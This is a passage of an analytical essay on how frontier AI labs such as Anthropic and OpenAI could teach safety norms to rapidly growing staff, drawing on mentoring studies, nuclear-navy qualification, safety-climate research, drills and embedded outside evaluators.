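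Critics suggested that Anthropic was moving away from its founders' safety-first identity. Their argument has some merit, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023 and the United States had no law requiring labs to pause, so neither reason for withdrawing the pledge was entirely new. A pledge to stop is most useful when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one as the cost was rising. The condition about competitors also gives Anthropic's leaders more discretion, because they have to judge how large their lead is, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

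The strength of the company's case depends on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have slowed anyone else. The pledge was valuable if a pause would have led rivals or governments to act, but it protected less than it seemed to if rivals would simply have taken Anthropic's customers. Neither side can prove its answer, but a lab that expects its staff to accept such a change should at least tell them which answer it believes and why.

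Some employees who were at Anthropic before the revision had probably joined partly because of the pledge, but roughly half of the staff at the end of September had arrived after the revision. Hiring new people doesn't gradually change a written standard, but leaders can change it for everyone in a day.

Staff had some warning of the strain on the company. A week before the revision, *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Amodei had admitted Anthropic struggled to balance safety with commercial pressure. Amodei gave a talk every fortnight, so he would also have had an early chance to explain the new policy and take questions, though whether he did isn't public.

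Amodei later said, in November, that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This gives staff a weaker standard than the old pledge did. Under the pledge, an engineer could ask whether a model had reached the stated capability and whether the safeguards were ready. The company still decided what counted as adequate, but she could argue about the evidence. She can argue much less when the test is what the chief executive believes.

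When a lab changes a rule, it can give new hires the old and new versions side by side, with its reasons for the change and the best objection from a member of staff. Bezos similarly attached his first letter to shareholders, from 1997, to each later annual letter, so readers could compare what he had promised with what he was now doing. Showing both versions would be uncomfortable for the lab's leaders, but otherwise half the company might not know that there had been a stricter rule.

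### Whether written norms change behaviour

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a lab's talks or documents change how its staff handle safety. The closest evidence comes from ordinary companies. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) pooled decades of research on unethical decisions at work. After accounting for other influences, they found that merely having a code of conduct had no detectable effect, but employees made fewer unethical choices where they thought their employer enforced its code.

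*The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015) compared the values that large American companies advertised on their websites with the companies' performance and found no relationship. Companies did perform better when employees considered their managers honest and ethical. However, the study measured business performance rather than safety, and success may also make employees think better of their managers.

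Both findings suggest that a lab should care more about whether staff see leaders act on its principles than about how well the principles are written. Amodei's aim of earning "a reputation of telling the company the truth" is sensible on this evidence, but a leader can be candid about a decision that breaks the rules. When a launch lead postpones a release because of an invalid test, he should tell the team which sentence of the safety framework he is applying. If he launches despite such a test, his manager should cite the same sentence when she asks him why.

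## Pairing newcomers with experienced staff

A safety framework can give every engineer the right to stop a training run, the weeks of computing in which a model learns. But a new engineer who reads the framework still won't know what happens to people who use that right. She is more likely to learn this from an experienced colleague who works with her than from a course.

### What a veteran can teach

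Suppose the monitoring system for a training run sends a new hire 40 alerts on an ordinary day. She can't treat them all as emergencies, so she watches which ones her colleagues act on. An experienced colleague could explain that 39 of them usually mean a slow machine, but that the team once stopped a run for three days because a test score jumped overnight. He could show her how to save a copy of the half-trained model before stopping a run, so that the team loses an hour of computing instead of a week. He might also know that the head of safety doesn't answer her phone at eleven at night, but her deputy does and can hold a launch.

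A lab should write down some of what its experienced staff have learned. But they often forget that they had to learn it, and parts of it are awkward to publish, such as that a certain launch lead ignores the first report of a fault but listens to the second.

Experience also helps people spot bad ideas that look good, which even a talented newcomer could approve. In Anthropic's (2025) study of its own staff, a security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way" and compared it to something a very talented junior engineer might suggest.

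Experienced staff pass on bad habits as easily as good ones. If one of them silences the test-score alert after two false alarms woke him last month, the newcomer will probably silence it too. A lab that pairs people therefore has to choose its mentors carefully.

### Buddies, reviewers and Claude

Many companies assign each newcomer a buddy, a colleague who answers everyday questions and has no say over the newcomer's pay. It is unclear whether any frontier lab does this for everyone. *Every New Employee Needs an Onboarding "Buddy"* (Klinghoffer, Young and Haspas, 2019) describes the results when Microsoft tried it. Among new hires who met their buddy at least once in 90 days, 56 percent said the buddy had helped them become productive quickly, compared with 97 percent of those who met more than eight times. Frequent meetings may have helped, but people also go back to a buddy who has already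 been useful.

Engineers can also learn from code review, in which a colleague reads a change before it goes into the company's shared code. Researchers can review experiment plans in the same way. If a newcomer plans a hacking test that stops after ten minutes, a reviewer who asks why catches the mistake and teaches the norm while the newcomer still has time to fix the plan.

This kind of teaching is becoming harder to fit in. Anthropic's share-sale filing said the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average in the summer of 2026, according to Rai, in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions in September and also reviews code. No veteran can read 45 times as much code as before, so a lab that wants to keep using review for mentoring would have to choose a few changes each week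 for a veteran and a newcomer to go through together.

Newcomers also ask Claude many of the questions they would once have asked a colleague. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. One estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came to him less often, though he thought they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees said collaboration in their team hadn't changed. The answers weren't anonymous, and people with strong views about Claude may have been more likely to take part, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

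Newcomers with a question about a programming language are probably right to ask Claude instead of an experienced colleague. Claude could also find the form for reporting a fault, but it is unlikely to know how a particular launch lead reacts to bad news unless someone has written that down. The colleague also learns what a newcomer has misunderstood from the questions she asks him. If she asks Claude how to silence an alert, for example, he may never find out that she wanted to silence it.

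### Apprenticeships before hiring

Some labs let people work beside experienced researchers for months before either side commits to a job. OpenAI planned the first cohort of its Residency for April 2022. It said the programme, which replaced two earlier ones, would shift from a taught curriculum towards work with teams on active projects. Residents come from fields such as physics and neuroscience. Lazarus (2025) reported in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* that the company treats them as full employees, offers a permanent job to nearly everyone who performs well, and had never had an offer refused. However, the advertisement for 2026, reposted by Opportunity Desk (2025), states only that some residents may be considered for permanent roles.

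Anthropic's Fellows Program began in March 2025 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows, who are not employees. Mentors pitch research projects, and each fellow chooses one and develops it with the mentor, usually aiming to publish a paper. Anthropic says over 65 percent of fellows have published work from their fellowship.

MATS, an independent nonprofit, runs a 12-week programme with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organizations. An analysis of its admissions, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, puts a typical cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Fellows can apply to stay for another 6 to 12 months, and roughly 80 percent of recent applicants were accepted, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

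| Programme | Length | Pay | Intake | What participants did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | $210,000 a year in 2025; $18,300 a month for 2026 | About 30 a year | Nearly all who did well got job offers, and all of those accepted |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Stipend, plus about $15,000 a month for computing | Over 200 since early 2025 | Over 35% joined Anthropic full-time |
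| MATS | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | About 120 per cohort | About 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security |

The MATS figure covers many employers. MATS counts more than 200 alumni at a group of organisations that includes the three labs, the British government's AI Security Institute and several nonprofits, but doesn't say how many work at each. People who apply to MATS usually want a career in safety already, so the 80 percent isn't all due to the programme.

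A lab should learn far more about a resident from four or six months of shared work than from a culture interview. A mentor sees whether the resident reports a result that undermines her own paper. But a resident who wants a permanent job also has a strong reason not to annoy the people who will decide whether to hire her. The lab could reduce that pressure by asking each mentor for an example of the resident disagreeing with them, and treating the lack of one as a gap in her record.

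Apprentices can also learn only from the work a lab lets them see. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship, a pilot running from September 2026 to February 2027, gives outside researchers a mentor, a stipend and computing support, but no access to internal systems. A fellow may learn how a careful researcher designs an evaluation, but she can't watch anyone stop a training run or delay a launch.

These programmes once supplied a larger share of staff than they do now. When OpenAI announced the Residency, its earlier mentorship schemes had produced more than 20 hires in three years, who made up one in six of its technical staff. Thirty residents would be less than 1 percent of the 3,500 people OpenAI reportedly planned to add in 2026. Judging by Anthropic's figures, about 70 fellows have joined the company, which is under 2 percent of its headcount growth since the end of 2024. The programmes are all for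 researchers and engineers, so a salesperson or launch lead hired from another company will have had no apprenticeship.

### What the mentoring studies found

Two meta-analyses compare people who had mentors with people who didn't. *Career Benefits Associated With Mentoring for Protégés* (Allen, Eby and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 43 studies of mentoring at work. Mentored people were more satisfied with their jobs and careers, but the differences in objective results such as pay were small. *Does Mentoring Matter?* (Eby, Allen and colleagues, 2008) also included research on students and young people. Mentored people had better attitudes, behaviour, health and careers, but the differences were again generally small.

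Psychologists usually call a correlation small when it is about 0.1. If half of a lab's newcomers had mentors and the correlation between having a mentor and some good outcome were 0.1, about 54 percent of those with mentors would do better than the typical newcomer, compared with 46 percent of those without.

Even that difference may not come from the mentoring. Ambitious people look for mentors, and senior staff prefer to help people who already seem promising, so those who were mentored might have done equally well without it. The studies also provide little evidence about safety, since a mentor could help someone get promoted by teaching her not to argue with launch leads.

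Random assignment keeps differences between people who get mentors and people who don't from distorting estimates of mentoring's effect. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (2020), Sandvik, Saouma, Seegert and Stanton paired salespeople at an American call centre at random and had some of the pairs hold structured conversations about how they handled calls. Average sales revenue rose by 24 percent, and much of the gain lasted after the meetings stopped. Conversations with high performers helped most, which suggests that people were learning techniques from each other.

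The same four economists later tested a formal mentoring programme for new salespeople, in *Should Workplace Programs Be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (2021). Mentoring raised sales when the company included everyone, but when it offered mentors only to people who asked for one, they sold little more than similar volunteers without a mentor. The newcomers who would have turned the programme down benefited most from it.

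For a lab, this is the most useful result in the literature, because it implies that the lab should assign mentors to everyone, not only to volunteers. An engineer who volunteers for a mentor would probably have asked someone for help on launch night anyway, but one who thinks she doesn't need help may approve the ten-minute test. A call centre does have an advantage over a lab, because a salesperson sees within the hour whether a new technique works, while an engineer may never find out whether the fault she reported would have mattered.

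### Facebook's Bootcamp

Facebook showed that a fast-growing company could put nearly all its new engineers through the same introduction. Andrew Bosworth, one of its early engineers, started Bootcamp in 2008. For about six weeks, new engineers, including senior hires, fixed real bugs in Facebook's code and attended talks, while experienced engineers took turns as their mentors. At the end, the newcomers chose which team to join.

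Newcomers had no permanent team yet, so they learned the company's habits before any one manager's. That would be valuable at a lab, where a launch lead could otherwise be the first person to tell a new engineer which faults count as minor. Rotating the mentors also spread the work, so no team lost its best engineer for a year.

Bootcamp taught the habits of a company whose motto was "move fast and break things", and it encouraged engineers to change the live site within days of arriving. A lab could borrow the format but change the first task, so that a new engineer starts by finding a fault in an old evaluation and arguing for a rerun.

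Facebook doesn't seem to have published a comparison of engineers who went through Bootcamp with those who didn't, so Bootcamp's effect on their conduct is unknown. Facebook also had more mentors to draw on than Anthropic does. It grew from 2,127 employees to 3,200 during 2011, adding about one person for every two already there.

### How the nuclear navy qualifies its operators

The US Navy has trained people to run reactors since the 1950s, and it says it has never had a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme until 1982, personally interviewed every officer who applied. Jimmy Carter, the future president, described his interview in *Why Not the Best?* (1975). Rickover asked whether he had always done his best at the Naval Academy. Carter started to say yes, thought about it and admitted that he hadn't. Rickover asked him why not and ended the interview, but Carter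 still got the job.

New officers spend about six months in classrooms studying subjects such as reactor physics, then about six months at a working training reactor. After that they join a ship, where they have to qualify again for each post. An officer carries a card listing the systems she must understand and the tasks she must perform. For each item, she finds a qualified crew member, who questions her or watches her do the task and then signs the card. When the card is full, a panel of senior crew questions her, and the captain decides whether she may stand watch alone.

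In the Navy, a signature means that a named person has seen the new officer do the work. The signer may be an experienced sailor whom she outranks, so she gets used to being corrected by someone of lower rank. The Navy also teaches "forceful backup", which means that anyone who sees a colleague making a mistake is expected to say so, whatever their ranks. Labs could use all of these practices. Few of Anthropic's new technical hires are junior, so many newcomers will be senior to the veterans who have to teach them.

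Much of the rest wouldn't transfer to an AI lab. The Navy's schooling lasts a year, and in November 2026 the median Anthropic employee had been at the company for less time than that. Navy reactors also change slowly, so a procedure that an operator learns this year will probably still apply when she trains someone else. An AI researcher may be testing an ability that no model had six months ago, and if there is no right procedure yet, nobody can sign to confirm that she knows it.

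Even a stable procedure can be wrong. When the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, investigators thought its reactor had probably shut down and the crew couldn't restart it in time. The Navy later made restarting faster. The overall record is also hard to credit to training alone, because Rickover insisted on cautious reactor designs and controlled how the Navy built and maintained them.

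Sailors have also cheated on qualification exams. In 2014 the Navy announced that it was expelling at least 34 of them over a cheating ring at a training site in South Carolina, where people had shared answers to an exam for at least seven years. The Navy found out when someone offered the answers to a senior sailor, who reported it. Even in an organization that takes qualification this seriously, a person can have a completed record without having learned the material.

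### How many mentors a lab has

Anthropic had roughly 2,000 staff in November 2025, judging from counts shortly before and after, and about 5,300 in September 2026. That means at least 1.65 employees who had joined since November for each one who was already there.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (Observer, 2026) gives roughly 2,300 for the end of 2025, while *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) gives 3,000 for early December. The last row of the table uses OpenAI's reported hiring plan.

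| Lab and starting point | Earlier staff | Later staff | Newer people per earlier one, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 2,000 | 5,300 | 1.65 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 (Observer) | 2,300 | 5,300 | 1.30 |
| Anthropic, December 2025 (Shibu) | 3,000 | 5,300 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI, March 2026, if it reached its target | 4,500 | 8,000 | 0.78 |

Shibu's figure is probably too high. Anthropic had about 1,800 people in September 2025, so it would have had to add 1,200 in a couple of months to reach 3,000 by December.

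Departures make the shortage worse. If one in ten of the earlier staff leaves each year, about 1,840 of the 2,000 were still there in September, and the ratio rises to nearly 1.9. About half of the 2,000 were themselves newcomers in November 2025.

One-to-one pairing is still possible, because newcomers don't all arrive at once. Anthropic added about 330 people a month. If each had a mentor for three months, about 1,000 mentors would be needed at any time, or half of the 2,000 earlier staff. At two hours a week per pair, the mentors would spend 2,000 hours a week, equal to 50 full-time jobs. A company of 5,300 could spare that time if it made mentoring a high enough priority.

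The lab would have more trouble finding mentors with the right experience. A veteran who has never seen anyone delay a launch can explain routine matters such as the expense system, but not how to delay a launch. If one in ten of the earlier staff, or 200 people, had helped stop a training run, postpone a release or refuse a large customer, there would be five newcomers for each of them. These 200 people would also be unevenly spread, and a new sales office might have none.

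Experienced staff are also some of the busiest people in the company. Labs lend experienced researchers to MATS and the fellowships, which takes up some of their limited time. Anthropic's staff now spend a median of 20 percent more time in meetings, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older*. Newcomers with questions also have to compete with Claude for attention. One engineer quoted by NDTV described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

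### Groups and sign-off lists

If 1,000 newcomers have to share 200 suitable veterans, a lab can compare how much time each arrangement would take from a veteran's week.

| Arrangement | Hours per veteran each week | Best use | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, an hour a week per newcomer | 5 | Admitting doubts and mistakes in private | The veteran cancels when busy |
| Groups of five, 90 minutes a week | 1½ | Comparing judgments on a difficult case | Quiet members stay quiet |
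| Ten half-hour tasks to sign off over three months | About 2 | Procedures that rarely change | Veterans sign without watching |

Five hours a week is too much for someone with a full-time job, so one-to-one mentoring by these veterans would probably stop in the first busy month. An ordinary buddy can handle everyday questions. The veteran-led groups should mix departments, so that a salesperson hears how an engineer got a launch delayed. The veteran can ask everyone to write down what they would do before anyone speaks, which makes quiet members less likely to just agree with whoever talks first.

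Sign-off lists suit the parts of the work that stay the same from one model to the next. To be signed off, an engineer who runs evaluations might have to find a wrong setting planted in a test, stop a practice run and restart it from a saved copy, and make a night-time call to the person who can hold a launch. She might also have to defend a test's validity to a veteran from another team who has no reason to want her launch to go ahead. Launch leads should complete the same list before they run a launch, even if they arrive with 20 years' experience.

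Anyone who has completed the list and shown that they can teach it could sign for later newcomers, so the number of signers would grow with the company. Training can't produce more people who remember an early launch that the lab delayed, which is a reason to spend their time on the groups. Each signature should also expire when the procedure changes. Otherwise, an engineer who learned to stop a run on last year's system may discover on launch night that the command no longer works.

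## How to check whether the norms have been learned

A completed sign-off list is evidence that a newcomer once did each task while a veteran watched. A lab also needs to know what she does on an ordinary day or on launch night. A manager, an internal auditor or an outsider can check this using six kinds of evidence. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest and shows how each would apply to the engineer who finds the ten-minute time limit.

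| Measure | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training completion | She reached the end of the course | Whether she remembers any of it |
| Knowledge test | She knows that release depends on a valid test | Whether she would tell a launch lead so |
| Safety-climate survey | Her team believes the lab rewards people who report faults | Whether the team would report one |
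| Language in messages | She writes like her colleagues | Whether she shares their values |
| Near-miss reports | Someone caught a fault in time | How many faults nobody reported |
| Drills and real decisions | She held her position when a launch lead objected | Whether she would do so with more at stake |

### Completion records and knowledge tests

Course completion records are most useful when they show low completion. If 98 percent of staff have finished a safety course, the lab still knows little about whether they have learned the norms, because people can click through a course while answering email. If only 60 percent of one sales office have finished it, their manager has probably not given them the time.

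Knowledge tests have better evidence behind them. In *Workplace Safety*, Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009) pooled 90 studies of workers in settings from steel mills to Swedish fishing boats. Knowing how to work safely correlated with doing so at 0.61, the highest correlation of any factor they examined. Its correlation with accidents was only −0.11, which could be due to chance, but that estimate came from just three samples totaling 461 people.

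A high score is weaker evidence about the engineer, because she also has to contradict someone senior. A lab can at least make the test harder by giving her a full test report that contains the wrong time limit and asking whether she would accept the result.

### What a safety-climate survey measures

Safety climate is what staff believe their organization really rewards and expects on safety, as measured by a survey. The psychologist Dov Zohar introduced the concept in 1980, and Griffin and Curcuruto quote his definition in a review of later research. Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers at 20 industrial companies in Israel. Workers in the same company tended to agree, and safety inspectors thought more highly of the safety programmes at companies with a better climate.

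The questions are mostly about the workplace, so respondents are less tempted to give flattering answers. Nearly everyone will agree that they care about safety, but an engineer may be more candid about the statement "In my team, people who delay a launch over a doubtful test get thanked for it", because she is describing her colleagues and manager.

Christian and colleagues compared climate with what workers did and how many accidents they had. They separated studies of individual workers' views of the climate from studies of views shared by a whole group.

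| What climate was compared with | One person's view | A group's shared view |
|---|---|---|
| Following safety rules | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Voluntary acts, such as speaking up or helping | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.14 | −0.39 |

The link between climate and voluntary acts is encouraging for a lab, because repeating an objection is closer to a voluntary act than to following a rule. However, the error ranges for rule-following and voluntary acts overlap, so climate may predict one no better than the other.

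The shared view is much more informative about accidents than individual views are. Suppose a company splits its teams into two halves, one with better climates and one with worse. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 63 percent of the better half would have fewer accidents than the typical team, compared with 37 percent of the worse half. If the company split individuals by their own views instead, the figures would be 54 and 46 percent.

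Much of this research relies on self-reports, which made up 92 percent of the measures of behaviour and accidents in the studies of individuals. A cheerful worker may rate both the company and himself highly. This bias can't explain the whole result for groups, because the correlation with group climate was stronger, at −0.42, when researchers used medical or official accident records than when they used self-reports.

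It is also hard to tell whether poor survey scores precede incidents or follow them. Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, matched a survey of 7,728 employees at 62 chemical sites to each site's incident records for the year before and the year after. Employees' ratings of how well their site kept up with routine housekeeping were related to environmental incidents in both years. A poor score may therefore signal future incidents, reflect past ones, or both.

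Factory workers also have a personal reason to be careful, since they are often the ones who get hurt. The engineer's faulty test mainly endangers strangers, so a good climate may change her behaviour less. A lab could check this by comparing its own survey results with its fault reports.

Anthropic surveys its staff internally, but the survey it published was about how they work with Claude. England's National Health Service publishes its annual staff survey, which includes questions about safety. According to *We are not getting safer* (2024), over 40 percent of staff could not say with confidence that their organization treats people fairly after an error or near miss, and ambulance services did particularly badly. If a lab published its staff's answers to the same questions each year, outsiders could compare them over time.

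### What staff emails reveal

Messages record what people wrote at work, so they avoid some of the biases of a questionnaire. *Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) used 10.24 million emails that 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology firm exchanged over five years to study how quickly people adapted to the firm's culture and what happened to those who didn't.

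Their software sorted words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words, which capture style more than subject. For each employee and month, it calculated each category's share of the words she sent (O) and of the words she received (I). It then measured the distance between the two:

Distance = ½ Σ O log₂(O/M) + ½ Σ I log₂(I/M)

M is the average of O and I, and Σ means summing over all the categories. The distance is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they have no categories in common. The employee's cultural fit is the negative logarithm of the distance, so she scores higher the more closely she matches her colleagues.

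Suppose the only categories were swear words and everything else. If swear words make up 10 percent of a newcomer's words but only 2 percent of the words she receives, the distance is about 0.022 and her fit is 3.8. If she cuts down to 3 percent, the distance falls to 0.0007 and her fit rises to 7.2. Staff at this firm matched each other more closely in swearing than in any other category.

On average, newcomers reached the firm's mean level of fit by the end of their first year. But an employee with very low fit had an estimated 46 percent chance of dismissal within three years, four times that of an employee with median fit. People who later resigned had adapted as well as those who stayed, but their fit began to fall about halfway through their time at the firm.

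How quickly newcomers adapted mattered at least as much as how well they fit at the start. Those who began with low fit and adapted quickly were less likely to lose their jobs than those who began with high fit and didn't adapt. Newcomers' initial fit varied widely, even though the firm strongly emphasized cultural fit in hiring. These findings come from one firm, with 68 dismissals and 56 resignations, and other differences between employees may explain part of them.

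For a safety norm, this measure is probably worse than a good survey, even though it records behaviour. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that some people act in ways that hide their real beliefs. The software also largely ignores what a message is about. An engineer who writes in her colleagues' style would get about the same score whether she wrote "the time limit looks fine" or "the time limit looks wrong". If she kept objecting, she might score worse, because she would use more negations than her colleagues.

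The method also intrudes on employees' privacy. The researchers kept the emails on secure servers at the firm, excluded messages to outsiders and company lawyers, and deleted the text and the employees' identities after processing. A lab that analysed its own Slack messages would be reading the doubts it had encouraged people to write down. If it uses the method at all, it should report results only for large groups and withhold those results from managers. Otherwise, newcomers could learn not to put their objections in writing.

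### Near misses and planted faults

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for AI companies, defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A lab should also count ordinary faults.

A low number of fault reports can mean either that there were few faults or that people kept quiet about them. Even injuries often go unreported. Beus's *Safety Climate and Injuries* cites an American government audit suggesting that workers fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or the loss of a bonus. A lab that rewarded teams for low fault counts would give them a reason not to report faults.

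A lab can estimate how many faults a team misses by planting some itself. Suppose it plants 10 faults in each team's tests. In one quarter, team A reports 8 of these and 24 real faults, while team B reports 2 of these and 4 real faults. If each team catches real faults at the same rate as planted ones, team A had about 30 real faults and missed about 6, while team B had about 20 and missed about 16. Without the planted faults, team B would have looked far more careful because it reported fewer real ones.

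These are rough estimates, because planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The lab also can't tell from the results whether team B missed the other eight faults or noticed them and didn't report them. It can ask the team, if it has made clear that nobody will get into trouble for the answer.

A lab can also record how long each report takes to resolve. A team that waits three weeks for replies to its reports will probably send fewer the next quarter.

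### Drills and real decisions

Unlike the role-play in a newcomer's first month, a drill takes place during ordinary work. On a practice release, for example, an assessor plants a wrong time limit, and the launch lead, who knows about the drill, dismisses the engineer's first report. The assessor watches whether she raises the problem again and whom she calls. The lab should tell all staff that drills happen a few times a year, without giving dates, and tell the engineer the same day that this was one. Secret tests could make people suspect that every genuine problem is a test.

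Launch leads need drills too. An engineer reports a fault in the lead's own project, and the assessor notes whether the lead asks for evidence or for the name of the engineer's manager.

People behave better than usual when they suspect a drill. AI evaluators face a similar difficulty. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to know whether results mean much outside the test setting. A drill also can't put an engineer's own stock at risk.

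Records of real decisions don't have that weakness, but the assessor has to choose them fairly. If leaders pick the cases, they will tend to pick ones that reflect well on them, such as a launch they delayed. The assessor could instead take the last 20 releases and the last 20 large deals, and note for each whether anyone objected, how senior the objector was, whether the decision changed and how the objector fared at the next pay review. If nobody objected to any of the 40, the planted faults can help show whether staff had nothing to object to or were keeping quiet.

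### When a good average hides a bad result

Company-wide results can mislead because teams in the same company differ. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that an organization's safety climate affected safe behaviour through the climate of each work group. They also found that group climates within one organization varied depending on how supervisors used their discretion.

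Suppose a lab of 1,000 people surveys all its staff and gives each person a drill suited to their job. In a salesperson's drill, a customer wants to use a model for something the lab forbids.

| Group | People | Comfortable raising a concern | Passed the drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, a year or more | 360 | 95% | 95% |
| Technical, under a year | 440 | 90% | 90% |
| Sales, a year or more | 80 | 90% | 80% |
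| Sales, under a year | 120 | 85% | 35% |
| Whole company | 1,000 | 91% | 84% |

Seventy-eight of the 120 recent sales hires failed the drill, accounting for half of all failures in the company. The lab's leaders could overlook this if they were pleased with the 91 and 84 percent. It barely shows in the survey, because most of these hires sincerely believe they would speak up.

Splitting the drill results by tenure alone would also hide the problem, because most newcomers are engineers, which raises the overall newcomer pass rate to 78 percent. Splitting by function alone gives an alarming 53 percent pass rate for sales, but the lab might then retrain experienced salespeople, most of whom don't need it.

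A lab that can't run 1,000 drills should test extra people from small groups. A random sample of 100 staff would include only about 12 recent sales hires. If the lab tested 20 of them and seven passed, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 57 percent. That is precise enough to show that they do worse than the engineers, but not to show how much worse.

The next step is to split the result by manager. Suppose the 120 recent hires work for six managers, with 20 in each team. In two teams 15 people each passed, and in the other four only three each did. All six teams had the same interviews and onboarding, so the lab should look first at what those four managers say when a deal is at risk. If every team had done equally badly, the lab would have more reason to suspect the onboarding or the commission scheme.

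The experienced salespeople may have done better because they learned the norms over time, because the people who would have failed have already left, or because the lab hired more carefully two years ago. Repeating the drill with the same 120 people a year later would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What outsiders now ask for

The European code's measure on "healthy risk culture" gives seven examples of what would indicate one. Three are that leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, and incentives discourage excessive risk. Another is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework. A fifth is that staff use the reporting channels and the company acts on what they report. The other two are an annual reminder of the whistleblowing policy and a ban on retaliation.

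These are sensible things to look for, but the European Commission sets no pass mark for any of them. A company could cite a survey in which 91 percent felt comfortable without having to publish it or break down the results by tenure. The measure is also aimed at people assigned to manage the most serious risks, so a company might leave out its sales staff. Signatories must, however, keep records to show the Commission's AI Office on request. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may comply with the underlying law in other ways, and that the Commission's enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

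The institute also grades labs in its AI Safety Index. Its 2025 whistleblowing indicators rely on companies' own documents and answers. They can show whether a lab has promised to protect the engineer, but not whether she would report the fault.

Outsiders could learn more if they worked inside the labs. In September 2026, Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. With that access, an evaluator could choose whom to interview from the full staff list, decide when to hold drills and read the records of past launches. But evaluators have mostly tested models, so they may need colleagues who know how to study organizations.

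The independence of embedded evaluators was still in dispute in October. Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Other evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited unnamed sources who said both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before would decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it only wanted to redact confidential information.

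Reuters reported that one idea under discussion was to have lab employees watch the evaluators at work to protect trade secrets. That may be reasonable when an evaluator is reading code, but it would make interviews about whether managers punish dissent unreliable. A salesperson four months into her job is unlikely to criticize her manager while a colleague takes notes.

Staff may be wary even without an observer. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a newcomer who has read about the dismissals needs to know exactly what she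 may tell an evaluator. A lab could tell her this in writing before the first interview and let the evaluator hold the interview in private.

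## Whether norms survive thousands of hires

An evaluator can find out whether a lab's staff speak up today, but several hundred more people will have joined within a couple of months. The best-known simulation of such growth gives more reason to hope that norms will survive than one might expect, given that each intake learns from people further removed from the founders. A study of real start-ups suggests that leaders who change how a company works can do more damage than new hires.

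### Harrison and Carroll's simulated company

In *Keeping the Faith* (1991), the organization researchers J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll used a computer to simulate how a company's culture passes from one set of employees to the next. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully she has taken on the culture. The average score measures the company's culture, and the program updates it at each step using three rules.

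The hiring rule sets the number of new hires from the company's growth and departures, then gives each one a starting score. A selective company's new hires have scores that are higher on average and closer together. Under the socialization rule, training and other efforts by management raise everyone's score, colleagues pull each person's score towards the company average, and some of what people have learned fades. Under the exit rule, employees with low scores are more likely to leave, because they dislike the culture or the company dismisses them, while others leave for unrelated reasons.

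Harrison and Carroll varied how selectively the company hired, how hard its managers worked at socialization, how fast it grew and how high its turnover was. Selective hiring and more effort by management both strengthened the culture. Even in a fast-growing company, the culture settled at a high level, and turnover made almost no difference.

These results make sense given the program's rules. When someone leaves, the company replaces her with a person it has selected and will train. Anyone who leaves because of the culture probably had a low score, so the company loses little. Growth brings in more newcomers, but managers in the program can train 1,000 people as thoroughly as 100. A lab can't count on training everyone that thoroughly, because its experienced staff have limited time for mentoring.

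The program also assumes that a company can double in size without becoming less choosy. 髙橋 (2021), in *組織文化の組織内浸透に影響を与える要因*, a Japanese study of what helps or hinders the spread of a culture, rebuilt the simulation without this assumption. In this version, recruiters meet applicants one at a time and begin to socialize them before deciding whom to hire. An applicant's chance of getting the job depends on her score (C), the company's growth rate (G) and its turnover rate (T), each between 0 and 1:

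Chance of being hired = C + (1 − C) × G / (1 − T)

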